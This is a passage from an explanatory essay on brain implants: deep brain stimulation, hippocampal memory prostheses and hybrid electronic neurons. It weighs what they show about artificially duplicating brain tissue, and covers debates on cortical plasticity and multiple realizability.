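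Symptoms usually return after the device is turned off, which suggests that the brain has not permanently relearnt normal movement. *Reappearance of Symptoms after GPi‐DBS Discontinuation in Cervical Dystonia* found that in dystonia of the neck, symptoms partly return immediately and reach their level before surgery within two days. Yet *Long-Term Clinical Outcome of Internal Globus Pallidus Deep Brain Stimulation for Dystonia* describes five people who kept their improvement for a median of 18 months after stimulation ended. They had used the device for a median of more than six years, and doctors had stopped it in four of them because they had been doing well for so long, so they are not typical. The brain probably adapts in dystonia, but most patients seem to need continued stimulation to maintain the adaptation.

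In Parkinson's disease, too, symptoms return when stimulation stops. *Anatomical Targets Associated with Abrupt versus Gradual Washout* (Cooper, Driesslein and colleagues, 2014) links the speed at which slowness of movement returns to the position of the lead. The return of symptoms can occasionally be dangerous. *Retrospective Multicenter Analysis of Withdrawal Syndrome in Parkinson's Disease Patients* (Ömercikoğlu Özden, Durmaz Çelik and colleagues, 2026) covers 210 patients, 28 of whom had a stimulator shut down, usually because its battery had run out. Most of the 28 stayed stable or got worse only temporarily, but three became so rigid and unwell that they needed intensive care. Medication often fails in such cases, but restoring stimulation can bring rapid recovery. One hypothesis is that over years of stimulation, the circuit adapts to the device and comes to depend on it.

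### Benefit in Parkinson's disease, and its limits

*How Does Deep Brain Stimulation Change the Course of Parkinson's Disease?* (Mahlknecht, Foltynie and colleagues, 2022) reviews six randomised trials that compared stimulation plus medical treatment with medical treatment alone. In one of them, Frances Weaver and colleagues assigned 121 people to stimulation and 134 to medical treatment. After six months, the stimulation group had gained 4.6 hours a day of good movement without troublesome involuntary movements.

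The same research programme also compared the two targets. Ostrem, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *10-year clinical outcomes of subthalamic nucleus versus pallidal deep brain stimulation*, followed 156 of these patients for up to ten years. They averaged about seven hours of good movement a day before surgery, 12.3 hours after two years and about 11 after ten, with little difference between the targets. The improvement in tremor lasted best. Slowness and balance had improved at two years, but these gains later faded, and by year seven average quality of life was back near its level before surgery. Only 77 people completed the ten-year visit, and those who joined the long-term study had also been younger and healthier than the original group, so the averages probably overstate the long-term benefits.

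The disease continues to progress. To estimate its severity without treatment, doctors withhold medication overnight and switch the stimulator off before testing movement. Mahlknecht and colleagues combined several long-term studies and found that the average score on these tests worsened from 44 points one year after surgery to 53 points after eight to ten years. In 30 patients, brain scans showed that uptake of a dopamine tracer fell by 10 to 12 per cent a year, about as fast as in people who take only medication. A post-mortem study compared 11 people who had received stimulation with 22 similar people who had not, and found no sign that stimulation had saved neurons.

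*Lack of progression of beta dynamics after long‐term subthalamic neurostimulation* reports a more hopeful result. In 18 people, neither beta nor the motor score had increased after three years, when measured with medication withheld and stimulation off. But the researchers waited as little as an hour after switching the stimulator off before measuring, so some of its slower benefits may not have worn off. *Cellular and Molecular Mechanisms of Neuroprotection in Deep Brain Stimulation*, a review from December 2025, concludes that no human study has shown stimulation to slow the disease.

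### Stimulation that responds to the brain

An adaptive stimulator is a closed-loop implant, which adjusts its stimulation according to the neural activity it records. In current systems for Parkinson's disease, the lead that delivers the pulses also records beta activity, and the pulse generator changes their amplitude in response. Koeglsperger and colleagues describe two kinds of system. A single-threshold system reacts quickly when beta activity crosses a set level, so it can suppress bursts that last only about half a second. A dual-threshold system adjusts stimulation over several minutes to keep beta activity between two levels, which suits the slower changes as each dose of medication takes effect and wears off.

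The largest trial so far is ADAPT-PD, which Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues (2025) report in *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease*. It enrolled 68 people already stable on continuous stimulation. Forty of them tried the dual-threshold system at home and 35 the single-threshold one. The aim was that at least half of each group would not lose two or more hours of good movement a day compared with continuous stimulation. This was true of 91 per cent of people on the dual-threshold system and 79 per cent on the single-threshold one.

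These figures show that adaptive stimulation was about as good as continuous stimulation for most of those who could use it, but not that it was better. Koeglsperger and colleagues put the average gain at about 1.4 hours of good movement a day, but individual results varied widely. Patients and doctors often knew which mode was in use, and the researchers chose the two-hour limit after the trial had begun. The analysis excluded a third of those enrolled because they could not tolerate adaptive stimulation or had unsuitable brain signals. Still, 44 of the 45 people who entered the long-term phase kept using adaptive stimulation. The single-threshold system used about 15 per cent less energy for stimulation, though recording brain activity can use about as much energy as this saves.

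According to Neumann and Darmani, Parkinson's disease is the only condition for which the FDA has approved adaptive stimulation. Researchers are also trying to match stimulation to particular movements. Fleeting and colleagues describe a system, developed by Doris Wang's team, that detects from brain activity when a leg is swinging forward and adjusts stimulation on the side of the brain opposite that leg. In a double-blind comparison with continuous stimulation, which included only five people, the system reduced falls without making other movement worse.

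### Treating the circuit that remains

A dopamine neuron receives signals from other neurons and releases dopamine in response, which changes how cells in the basal ganglia react to their other inputs. A stimulator contains no dopamine, and surgeons usually place it in a different part of the circuit from the dying cells. Most patients still take levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, but they need a lower dose. In Ostrem and colleagues' subthalamic group, the average daily dose of medication, converted to its levodopa equivalent, fell from 1,283 milligrams before surgery to 829 two years later.

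Lesions also work, which is even stronger evidence that stimulation does not replace the lost neurons. Destroying part of the subthalamic nucleus can relieve the same symptoms, so the relief does not require an artificial part that does the nucleus's work, let alone the work of the dopamine neurons. Stimulation changes a circuit whose abnormal activity was interfering with movement, and the surviving neurons then produce the movement.

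An adaptive stimulator is somewhat closer to a component in Chalmers's sense, because its output depends on the state of the neurons around it. But in the approved use it tracks only the strength of one rhythm, which many neurons produce together, and adjusts a pulse that reaches everything nearby. An artificial duplicate of even one neuron would have to respond to that neuron's own inputs and signal to its own targets. A person can therefore have electronics deep in the brain for ten years, and rely on them to move well, without the device taking over any neuron's function.

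## How close any device has come to duplicating brain tissue

A deep brain stimulator replaces no part of the brain even though it sits inside it, while a cochlear implant in the ear takes over part of the hair cells' job. A device's position is therefore a poor guide to how close it comes to being an artificial duplicate. The signal it receives, what it does with that signal and what it passes on to living tissue are more useful guides.

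### Four things a device can do

A device can replace transduction, as a cochlear implant does for sound and PRIMA does for light.

A device can also bypass a break in a pathway by carrying the signal to healthy tissue on the other side. An auditory brainstem implant does this for a patient who has lost the auditory nerve. It also replaces transduction, so the categories overlap. A bypass succeeds if the signal arrives in a usable form, whether or not the device handles it as the lost tissue did.

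A device can instead modulate a circuit by changing how existing neurons fire, as deep brain stimulation does.

The most ambitious kind of implant would replace internal processing. It would receive signals from neurons, transform them as the missing tissue would have, and send the result to other neurons. Gradual replacement would consist almost entirely of this, because most neurons in the brain get their input from other neurons. Of the devices researchers have tried in people, an experimental memory device for the hippocampus comes closest. The hippocampus is a structure deep in each side of the brain that people need to form new memories of facts and events.

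### What counts as a match

Suppose a neuron receives signals A, B and C from three other neurons and fires whenever at least two arrive together. During one task, A and B always arrive together and C stays silent. A device that only copied A would match the neuron throughout the task, but it would fail as soon as A arrived alone. A better device might give the right output for all eight combinations of inputs. If the neuron then learnt to fire in response to C alone, that device would also fail unless it could learn in the same way.

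Premise 1, that an artificial duplicate is possible, requires the duplicate to match the original's output for all inputs and over time. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, the philosopher Rosa Cao (2022) argues that a unit's "output" should include the changes it makes to its own state, because these alter how it responds later. She allows that this plasticity may not matter much if the goal is to duplicate a few hundred milliseconds of brain activity, but a replacement part would have to last for years.

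Experiments on memory devices usually test whether the animal or patient gives the right answer. This is a much easier test than whether the device's outputs match those of the tissue, because the rest of the brain may be able to produce a right answer even when many of the device's outputs are wrong.

### How the hippocampal device predicts spikes

In a healthy hippocampus, neurons in the CA3 region send signals to neurons in the neighbouring CA1 region. Researchers at the University of Southern California (USC) and Wake Forest built a device to do the work of this connection. As USC ITEMS's *Hippocampal Prosthesis* explains, electrodes record spikes in CA3, and a chip uses them to predict the spikes that CA1 should produce. Other electrodes then stimulate CA1 in the predicted pattern.

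Cutsuridis (2019), in *Memory Prosthesis*, lists the ingredients of the prediction. For each CA1 output, the model adds up three quantities at every moment:

w = u + a + n

Here u is the combined effect of recent CA3 spikes, a is the after-effect of the output's own recent spikes, and n is random noise. The model predicts a spike whenever w reaches a threshold.

*Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* (Deadwyler, Berger and colleagues, 2013) uses functions called Volterra kernels to calculate the effect of the CA3 spikes. The simplest kernel is a curve that shows how much a spike contributes depending on how long ago it occurred. Others account for interactions between spikes, since two close together may have more or less than twice the effect of one.

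As an example with invented numbers, suppose the threshold is 1 and two recent CA3 spikes contribute 0.6 and 0.3. Their sum, 0.9, is below the threshold, but if the interaction between them adds 0.2, u is 1.1 and, ignoring noise, the model predicts a spike. If the CA1 cell has just fired, a might be −0.4, which lowers the total to 0.7, so the model predicts no spike.

The researchers fit these functions to recordings from the animal or patient who will use the device. Cochlear implant users, by contrast, have to learn an unfamiliar signal. Brent Roeder, who works on the project at Wake Forest, said in Physics World's *Neural prosthetic aims to boost memory* that most interfaces rely on the brain to make sense of their input, while his group tries to match what the brain is already doing.

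The model does not simulate the synapses, dendrites or glia that link CA3 to CA1. That is not a fault in itself, but a formula fitted to recordings from one task may not be accurate in other situations.

### Lost and borrowed memories in rats

At the start of the rats' task, a lever appeared on the left or the right. The rat pressed it and then had to poke its nose into a sensor on the opposite wall until a delay ended. Both levers then appeared, and pressing the one it had not pressed before earned a drop of water. So the rat had to remember only which side the first lever was on. Each hippocampus held 16 electrodes, eight in CA3 and eight in CA1.

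The strongest evidence that the device can replace processing comes from rats in which the connection no longer worked. Cutsuridis reports that after a chemical lesion the rats succeeded less than 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing between two levers, and that the device raised this to over 90 per cent. A 2012 abstract from USC describes the damage as a block on CA1's function. On either description, CA1 was still there, and the device stimulated it. The device replaced the step from CA3's spikes to a pattern for CA1, and living tissue carried out the remaining processing.

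Deadwyler and colleagues also describe tests on nine trained rats without such damage. Stimulating CA1 in a pattern associated with success as the rats pressed the first lever helped them remember across delays of up to a minute. The same pattern had no effect when delivered three seconds later, and patterns from a model with scrambled settings sometimes made performance worse. The benefit therefore depended on the pattern and timing of the stimulation, so a general effect on the hippocampus can't fully explain it.

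The researchers then sent patterns from one rat to another. The six donors had mastered the task with long delays. The five recipients knew the basic routine but had never waited longer than the one to three seconds it took to reach the opposite wall. A donor and a recipient performed the task at the same time in separate boxes, with the first lever on the same side for both. When the donor's CA3 activity predicted a strong memory, the equipment delivered the donor's pattern to the recipient's CA1, and the recipient then had to wait 8, 12 or 16 seconds. Recipients did better with the donor's pattern than without it, though not as well as fully trained rats.

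Deadwyler and colleagues call this the transfer of a memory code. But the recipient had just pressed the same lever itself, so the stimulation may have strengthened a memory that was already forming. The donors' training still seemed to matter, because stimulation with the recipients' own patterns did not help.

The result also suggests that the device does not work by reproducing what each neuron would have done. Patterns from two different donors helped the same recipient about equally, even though no two rats have hippocampi that correspond cell for cell. A pattern that works in several brains probably carries coarser information, such as "left" or "right".

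Some of the benefit probably came from changes in the rats' own synapses. After sessions with stimulation, CA1 responded more strongly to signals from CA3. In a separate group of five rats that had many such sessions, performance gradually improved even on trials without stimulation.

Cutsuridis points out that the researchers tested the device on only one task, in well-trained animals, and that its model could not learn from experience. A later version included a rule for strengthening and weakening connections, but Cutsuridis considers the rule far too simple to capture what happens at real synapses. The device therefore matched the lost connection in rats well enough for one task, but it would have stopped matching if the connection had kept changing with experience.

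### The device in patients

The people who have tried the device were epilepsy patients in hospital. Surgeons had placed electrodes in their brains to find where their seizures began, and removed the electrodes afterwards. Each patient's hippocampus stayed in place, so none of these studies tested whether the device could work without it.

The first human results came in 2018, when Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* reported that short-term memory improved by 35 to 37 per cent over baseline. Mo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, say that the study had eight patients and that nobody yet knows whether the effect extends to larger groups or other tasks.

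They also say that eight people in total have tried the live model, which calculates CA1's pattern from CA3's activity as it happens. However, Roeder, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, list 13. The live model raised the share of correct answers on a picture recognition test from 66 to 90 per cent in four of their patients with no history of head injury, and from 74 to 81 per cent in five who had had serious head injuries.

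In the same paper, Roeder and colleagues say that a true memory prosthesis must replace the output of the hippocampus as well as bypass damage, a standard that none of these results meets. The live model cannot do this for someone whose hippocampus has already failed, because fitting it requires recordings of reasonably normal activity. The researchers therefore began looking for fixed codes, patterns of stimulation that would represent particular kinds of content whatever state the brain was in.

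Roeder, She and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, tested stimulation codes for categories of pictures in 14 patients. They recorded activity in each patient's hippocampus during a task with pictures of animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles. For each category, they calculated a code, a four-second pattern of pulses that kept only the elements distinctive to that category. The patients then saw more pictures, some with the code for the picture's category, some with the code for another category and some with no stimulation. About 15 to 75 minutes later, they rated how familiar each picture looked.

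According to the abstract, memory changed significantly in 22.4 per cent of patient and category combinations, with nearly two gains for each loss. The body of the paper gives a slightly lower figure for the correct codes, 20.9 per cent, based on nine gains and five losses in 67 combinations. In the six patients who had impaired memory and received stimulation on both sides, gains outnumbered losses by nine to two. But when all categories were combined, only three of the 14 patients improved and four got worse.

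The codes for the wrong category are a more revealing test because they should not have helped. They produced seven gains and nine losses, changing memory about as often as the right codes did. The difference between the two sets of results could easily be due to chance, and Roeder and colleagues accept that the codes were less specific than they had intended. On average, each patient saw only six or seven pictures per category with the right code. The researchers estimated the study's statistical power at about 10 per cent, so it would miss a real effect of the expected size about nine times out of ten.

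These fixed codes are also further from an artificial duplicate than the live model was. A neuron's output depends on its neighbours' activity, but the device delivers the same pattern for "animal" regardless of activity in CA3.

### Electronic neurons in living circuits

The closest anyone has come to the first step in Chalmers's scenario is an experiment with lobster neurons. In October 1999, the University of California, San Diego (UCSD, 1999) announced that its scientists had connected an electronic neuron to a group of 14 living ones from the California spiny lobster. According to the team's account, published by the American Physical Society (APS), they first deliberately damaged one of the circuit's neurons. The intact neurons then fired so irregularly that muscles could not have used their signals. When the researchers replaced the damaged neuron with the electronic one, the circuit's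 natural activity returned.

In this case an artificial part stood in for a particular neuron, taking signals from living cells and sending signals back. But the part was a simple analogue circuit that imitated the rise and fall of a neuron's voltage, and the test was whether a small network recovered its rhythm. A rhythm that many cells maintain together may continue even when a rough substitute replaces one of them. The experiment also did not show that the electronic neuron would have continued to match the original neuron as that neuron changed.

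Researchers have since joined artificial and living neurons in several other ways. *Trends and Challenges in Neuroengineering* describes how Le Masson and colleagues rebuilt a circuit linking the thalamus and cortex from living thalamic neurons and artificial ones. They used it to show how inhibition can cut the cortex off from the senses, much as happens in sleep. In *Generation of Locomotor-Like Activity in the Isolated Rat Spinal Cord*, an electronic rhythm generator stimulated two sites in a newborn rat's spinal cord, and the cord responded with the alternating left and right activity that walking requires. In *Living-Neuron-Based Autogenerator*, Gerasimova, Beltyukova and colleagues (2023) connected an electronic neuron to slices of mouse hippocampus so that each influenced the other, and their spikes synchronised.

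Together these experiments show that electronics and neurons can exchange signals in both directions, as Chalmers's first chip would have to do. They provide little evidence about whether a chip could exchange all the signals that matter.

### The case against artificial duplicates

These devices are all fairly crude, and better engineering might overcome many of their failings. Several philosophers and scientists think the problem goes deeper.

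Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, argues that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate makes no sense, because functional similarity comes in degrees. If a process takes a millisecond longer in a chip than in the neuron it replaces, the two do not function identically. One such difference may be trivial, but the differences would add up as billions of neurons were gradually replaced. The person's behaviour would change at least slightly, so there would no longer be any reason to assume that their experience stayed the same.

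When Godfrey-Smith gave the paper as a talk, Chalmers answered that neurons are noisy, so the same input can produce a range of outputs. If a chip's output falls within that range, the neuron might have produced it too, and nobody could fairly call it a mistake. Godfrey-Smith replies that this works for a single operation but not over time, because neurons' own activity keeps changing them and the effects compound.

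But noise compounds in living brains too. If a person could live the same year twice with different random noise, their brain would end up different in many small ways. So a duplicate only has to stay within the range of courses the living brain could have taken, which means learning as neurons do.

Small functional differences also don't explain a large loss of experience. If Joe, Chalmers's spectator with a half-replaced brain, spoke a few milliseconds late but still reported brilliant red uniforms, it would be almost as strange for his experience to have faded as it would be without the delay. Godfrey-Smith's argument is strongest if the differences grow large, and whether they would depends on what neurons do.

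Neurons do much more than add up inputs and fire. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, uses Cao's example of nitric oxide, which carries signals between neurons. Because it is a gas that passes freely through cell membranes, it does not stay within synapses. To respond to it as a neuron does, a chip would have to detect it in more places than Seth considers feasible. Godfrey-Smith notes that the philosopher Ned Block makes a similar point about transmitters that seep slowly through the fluid around cells, and about direct channels between neurons that let many kinds of molecule through.

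Seth's other example concerns metabolism, the chemical processes that keep a cell alive. In 2023, Chintaluri and Vogels found that some spikes help protect a neuron from a build-up of damaging forms of oxygen. When a neuron fires can therefore depend on its own chemical needs as well as on the signals it receives. Cao argues that evolution has entangled the brain's metabolism with its information processing in many ways. For instance, cells use the molecule ATP to store and release energy, but neurons and astrocytes also use it as a signal.

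A chip does not need protection from damaging forms of oxygen, but its neighbours would still be used to receiving the extra spikes. To match the neuron, the chip would have to calculate when those spikes would have occurred by keeping track of the chemistry of a cell that no longer existed. This is possible in principle, but Cao points out that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation. A chip the size of a neuron would have to do its calculations in real time.

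Seth accepts that examples like these don't prove that silicon could never do a neuron's job, but he thinks they remove the presumption that it could. Cao's doubts are mainly about duplicating everything a brain does in ordinary life. She is agnostic or even optimistic about reproducing a very specific ability under restricted conditions, because far fewer properties then matter. One of her examples is artificial neural networks that recognise objects somewhat as the visual system does. The rat device also fits this description well, since the rats only had to remember which of two levers they had pressed. Its success is therefore compatible with Cao's view that a whole brain would be far harder to duplicate.

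### Which details have to be duplicated?

A duplicate has to match only the functionally relevant properties of brain tissue. Cao mentions that the brain is greyish pink, but nobody thinks its replacement would have to be. One reply to the biological objections is that more of a neuron's properties may be irrelevant to its function than Seth and Cao suppose.

The blog post *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* collects several versions of this reply. Leonard Dung argues that to show only living things can be conscious, Seth would have to identify a feature that only living things can have and then show that consciousness requires it. Matthias Michel adds that many biological processes, such as digestion and fighting infection, are unconscious, so a process's role in keeping us alive is no reason to link it with consciousness.

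These replies work better against Seth's broader claim that consciousness depends on life than against his doubts about duplicates. A chip that left out nitric oxide might preserve everything that matters to the mind. But if leaving it out changed when other neurons fired, the result would not be a functional isomorph, and Chalmers's argument would not apply. The surgeons would need some other reason to think the omission was harmless.

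Godfrey-Smith suspects that consciousness depends partly on large-scale electrical rhythms, which arise from activity across many neurons and involve more than their spikes. Part of his evidence is that when a fly attends to a flickering object, rhythms of 20 to 30 cycles a second in its brain synchronize with the flicker. When researchers used a reward circuit to make a different object more attractive, the rhythms tended to synchronize with that object instead. Block has objected that if such rhythms mattered much to consciousness, flickering electric lights should have obvious effects on our experience. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question but does not answer it.

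Even if Godfrey-Smith is right, the rhythms may not require living cells. He thinks engineers might be able to build a machine with similar rhythms, although its hardware would have to be very different from today's computers. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, doubts that many of the properties on Seth's list are unique to living things. Some experimental chips, for example, already work in continuous time and depend on fine details of timing. Kleiner warns that if biological naturalists tie consciousness to such properties, they may soon have to count some machines as conscious. If they instead keep choosing whichever properties machines still lack, they will have to change their theory each time machines gain one.

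The blog post points out that the objections from Cao and Godfrey-Smith count against silicon duplicates but not against organizational invariance. Cao says the same of her own argument. Seth cites Block for the charge that the replacement argument begs the question, but the post reports that Block has changed his mind about it.

Premise 1 does not require the artificial neuron to be made of silicon, and one could in principle release and detect real nitric oxide. If engineers could build an artificial neuron that matched a living one in every relevant way, premise 1 would be true even if no silicon chip could do the same. The replacement argument would then apply to brains made of such parts, but it would give less support to the idea that a mind could run on an ordinary computer.

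Seth mentions that researchers could investigate how much detail a duplicate would need by using existing measures of whether knowing a system's small-scale details improves predictions of its large-scale behaviour. If a neuron's inputs and past spikes predicted its future spikes as well as a full account of its molecules did, a duplicate could ignore the molecules. Engineers design computers so that programmers can ignore the hardware in this way, but Seth thinks evolution may have separated the brain's large-scale behaviour from its small-scale details only partly, or not at all.

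## Plasticity: what it means when the brain adapts to a device

Cochlear implant users come to understand speech better mainly because their brains adapt. People usually credit this improvement to plasticity, but they use the word for at least three different things, which have different consequences for the gradual replacement argument.

### Three things called plasticity

Sometimes "plasticity" means learning to interpret a new signal, as when an implant user comes to hear a pattern of pulses as a word. Used this way, the term describes what the person can now do but doesn't specify what has changed in the brain.

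Plasticity can also mean that existing connections get stronger. In mice, each whisker has its own small patch of cortex, but some cells in neighbouring patches also respond to that whisker. Zeiger and colleagues (2021) destroyed the patch for one whisker. No new cells in the surrounding patches began responding to that whisker. The cells that already did responded more strongly, but only after the researchers plucked the other whiskers, so that the mouse had to rely on the remaining one.

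In its strongest sense, plasticity means cortical reorganisation, in which an area of cortex takes on a new function after losing its usual input. One example is the popular claim that touch "takes over" a blind person's visual cortex.

A person might need only stronger connections between neurons to learn a new signal. Researchers disagree about whether the brain can also give an area a job it could not do before. If it can, it might use almost any spare tissue to make up for a missing part or a poor implant; otherwise, compensation depends on what the surviving tissue could already do.

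### The case against reorganisation

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, argue that reorganisation in this sense does not exist. They set three conditions for it. The area must receive a new kind of input, it must perform a computation it does not perform in a typical brain, and the rest of the brain must use the result to guide behaviour. They review the best-known studies and find that none convincingly meets all three.

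Some of the most famous evidence of plasticity comes from monkeys that had lost a finger. In the 1980s, Michael Merzenich and colleagues touched the monkeys' remaining fingers while recording from the area of cortex that responds to touch on the hand. They mapped this area by assigning each spot to the finger that produced the largest response there. On these maps, the neighbouring fingers seemed to have taken over the missing finger's territory. But a map made this way can change even if the responses to the remaining fingers stay the same. To use invented numbers, if a spot responds with a strength of 10 to the index finger and 6 to the middle finger, the researchers would assign it to the index finger. After the index finger is lost, they would assign the spot to the middle finger, even though its response to that finger is still 6.

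Apparent remapping can be an artefact of the analysis, as Wesselink and colleagues (2022) showed in people. When they numbed the index finger with a nerve block, the neighbouring fingers appeared to invade its territory in the brain. But the same invasion appeared in scans from before the block when the researchers left the index finger out of the analysis. Makin and Krakauer think only some remapping is an artefact of this kind, and that the rest comes from existing inputs that grew stronger.

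In one experiment, three cats born deaf were better than three hearing cats at detecting motion and at locating things at the edge of their vision. Researchers then temporarily switched off parts of the auditory cortex by cooling them. When they cooled an area that normally helps to locate sounds, the deaf cats lost their advantage in locating things by sight. The area seems to have still worked out where things were, but using vision instead of hearing. In another experiment, cooling a visual area left both deaf and hearing cats unable to do a visual task, so the auditory cortex had not become a substitute for the visual cortex.

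A cochlear implant allows a more direct test, because it supplies the input that the auditory cortex never had. Land and colleagues (2016) gave implants to adult cats, some deaf from birth and some with normal hearing, and recorded from one of the auditory areas that contribute to deaf cats' better vision. The area responded to the implant about equally in both groups. More of its neurons responded to sights in the deaf cats than in the hearing ones, but far fewer than responded to the implant, so years without sound had not turned it into a visual area. These responses do not show that the deaf cats could make sense of what they heard. Makin and Krakauer note that children born deaf benefit substantially from receiving an implant in infancy, but that those over seven can still gain a reasonable amount of hearing.

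The hardest evidence for Makin and Krakauer to explain comes from experiments on newborn ferrets, in which surgeons redirected signals from the eye to the auditory part of the thalamus. The ferrets' auditory cortex developed a map of the angles of edges, much like the one in a normal visual cortex. The animals could use the redirected pathway to detect light, and lost this ability when researchers destroyed the auditory cortex. Makin and Krakauer accept that the input and the map were new, but reply that detecting a light does not require information about angles, so nobody has shown that the ferrets used the new map. This is a fair point about what the experiments tested, but it barely protects their position, and a test in which the ferrets had to tell angles apart could settle the question. The experiments also required surgery that does not resemble any ordinary injury.

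### Scanning people before and after amputation

Until recently, studies of human amputees compared them with other people, so nobody could tell whether the brain's map of the body had changed in a particular person. For *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* (2025), Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues scanned three adults twice before they lost an arm and again three and six months afterwards. They scanned one of the three again after a year and a half and another after five years. Sixteen people with both arms served as controls.

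In the scanner, the participants tapped individual fingers, pursed their lips and curled their toes. After the amputation, they tried to move the fingers of the missing hand, which all three could still vividly feel. Their brain activity during these attempts closely resembled that from before surgery. The researchers trained a program on the earlier scans to identify individual fingers, then tested it on each person's last scan. It was right about 90 per cent of the time for two of them and 67 per cent for the third, well above chance for all three. The third person had limited control of the hand before the operation and was last scanned five years after it. Activity from the lips did not spread into the hand area, contrary to what the monkey studies would have predicted.

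Three people is a small sample, and in some analyses activity had become slightly less specific to individual fingers. But the results fit those from 26 other amputees, who had lost an arm or hand an average of 23.5 years earlier and showed no greater lip-related activity in the hand area.

Interviewed for Askham (2025), *Adult human cortex does not reorganize after amputation*, the neuroscientist Ben Godde raised several objections to the study by Schone and colleagues. The monkey researchers had mapped responses to touch, whereas Schone and colleagues mapped movement, which depends partly on signals from within the brain, so a map driven by touch might still have changed. Makin, who led the amputation study, answers that moving the lips also stimulates their touch receptors, so an expanding lip map should have shown up. Godde also suggests that the participants' injuries might have altered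 their maps before the first scan. That is possible, but Schone and colleagues found that overall hand activity before surgery was normal compared with the controls.

Godde's other objection is partly about terminology. He agrees that losing an input unmasks existing connections, but says the resulting change in how neurons respond is already a form of functional reorganisation. Makin and Krakauer could accept that this change occurs without calling it reorganisation. What matters for the gradual replacement argument is how much the surviving tissue can take on, and unmasking can only bring out abilities that were already there.

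### What blind people's visual cortex does

Defenders of reorganisation have better evidence from people who were born blind. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, accept Makin and Krakauer's conditions as a reasonable test of reorganisation in the strict sense, but doubt that unmasking can explain everything the visual cortex does in these people. It responds more to meaningful words than to meaningless ones, and more to sentences with complicated grammar. In one study, people with stronger responses did better on a grammar test. It also responds more to harder arithmetic. An area that works out where things are could plausibly do so from sound as well as sight, but grammar and arithmetic have no obvious visual equivalent.

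Some researchers conclude that the human cortex is "pluripotent" at birth, meaning any area could develop many different functions depending on the signals it receives. This would explain why several of these responses are stronger or more specialised in people born blind than in people who lost their sight as adults.

Makin and Krakauer reply that complex tasks involve too many processes at once to show which of them the visual cortex is performing. They also want evidence that the visual cortex contributes to the result. In one experiment, magnetic pulses over the visual cortex doubled the errors that blind people made when reading Braille. But such pulses also affect other areas, and in this experiment they disrupted reading more than pulses over the brain's touch area did, which would be odd if the visual cortex were only helping with touch.

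Evidence from infants complicates both positions. *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* compared brain scans of 475 infants, 30 blind adults and 50 sighted adults. In infants and blind adults, activity in the secondary visual areas rose and fell more closely with activity in the prefrontal cortex, which supports reasoning and other complex thought, than with the areas for hearing, touch and movement. Sighted adults showed the reverse. So experience does shape the visual cortex, as defenders of reorganisation say. But the links with the prefrontal cortex apparently exist from the start, and sight weakens them, so blindness does not create them.

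The evidence is now strongly against a takeover in adults who lose an input, though it remains possible that in people who never had the input, an area develops a function it would not otherwise have had. Most of the retinal implant users described earlier had once seen normally, and many cochlear implant users had once heard, so their improvement probably comes from learning and strengthened connections in areas that were always suited to the task.

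### Does plasticity support multiple realizability?

Philosophers have also used plasticity to argue that mental states are multiply realizable. Ned Block and Jerry Fodor did so in 1972, and in 1993 Ronald Endicott called the brain's plasticity the most interesting problem for those who want to identify mental states with physical ones. If a stroke destroys the language areas on the left of the brain and the right side takes over, the person can apparently have the same thoughts with a different part of the brain. The argument would then have evidence from human beings and wouldn't need to rely on octopuses or imaginary robots.

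In *Does Neuroplasticity Support the Hypothesis of Multiple Realizability?*, Maimon and Hemmo (2022) argue that neuroplasticity is not evidence for multiple realizability. They say that a mental state is multiply realized only if the physical states that produce it share no relevant physical property, because otherwise the mental state could be identical to the shared property. They look for such a property in each kind of plasticity.

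Learning changes a person's synapses, but it also changes their mental state, so it isn't an example of multiple realization, which requires the same mental state with a different brain. When the right hemisphere supports language after a stroke, it relies on existing connections that the left hemisphere had been inhibiting. Recovery by this route is limited, and people tend to recover best when parts of the left hemisphere survive and resume their earlier function.

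Blind people's visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille. The same happens in sighted people who have worn a blindfold for several days, and the effect vanishes almost as soon as they take it off. New connections could not have formed and disappeared so quickly, so the pathway from touch must already have existed. Maimon and Hemmo see two possibilities. If Braille reading gives blind people something like visual experience, the same mental state accompanies the same physical state, activity in the visual cortex. If it does not, two different experiences accompany the same physical state, which would mean that the physical facts do not determine the mental ones.

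The second option is unconvincing. Two people's visual cortices can both be active but in very different patterns, and those patterns could explain why their experiences differ.

The best answer to the whole argument is that its test is too strict. *Functional kinds in the special sciences* (2020) requires only interestingly different ways of playing the same role, using physical kinds that some independent classification treats as distinct. Car engines pass this test. Some use carburettors and others use fuel injection, and it would be strange to deny the difference because both burn fuel. A function's realization can also change while the function stays in the same region. *Brain lesions and multiple realization* points out that there might be many ways of assembling neurons within the primary visual cortex to do its job.

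This answer meets the objection to multiple realizability, but plasticity remains weak evidence for it. Vold, in *The What And Where Of Mental States*, separates where a mental state is located from what it is made of. When language moves from the left side of the brain to the right, its location changes, but it still depends on living neurons of much the same kind. Even on the looser test, then, plasticity tells us little about whether silicon could replace those neurons. Vold adds that functionalism could be true even if every mental state in fact had only one physical realization, so functionalists can drop the argument from plasticity and keep their view.

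Maimon and Hemmo's own theory also seems to leave room for artificial minds. They allow that two systems can share the physical property that constitutes a mental state while being "wildly and radically different" in other respects. Under their theory, an artificial brain with that property would seem to have the mental state. Whether it could have the property depends on what the property is, which nobody yet knows.

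### When living tissue makes up the difference

Plasticity also affects what we can learn from implants about premise 1, that an artificial duplicate is possible. When a device restores a function, the surrounding tissue may have changed to make a cruder signal useful, so the recovery alone doesn't show that the device does what the lost part did.

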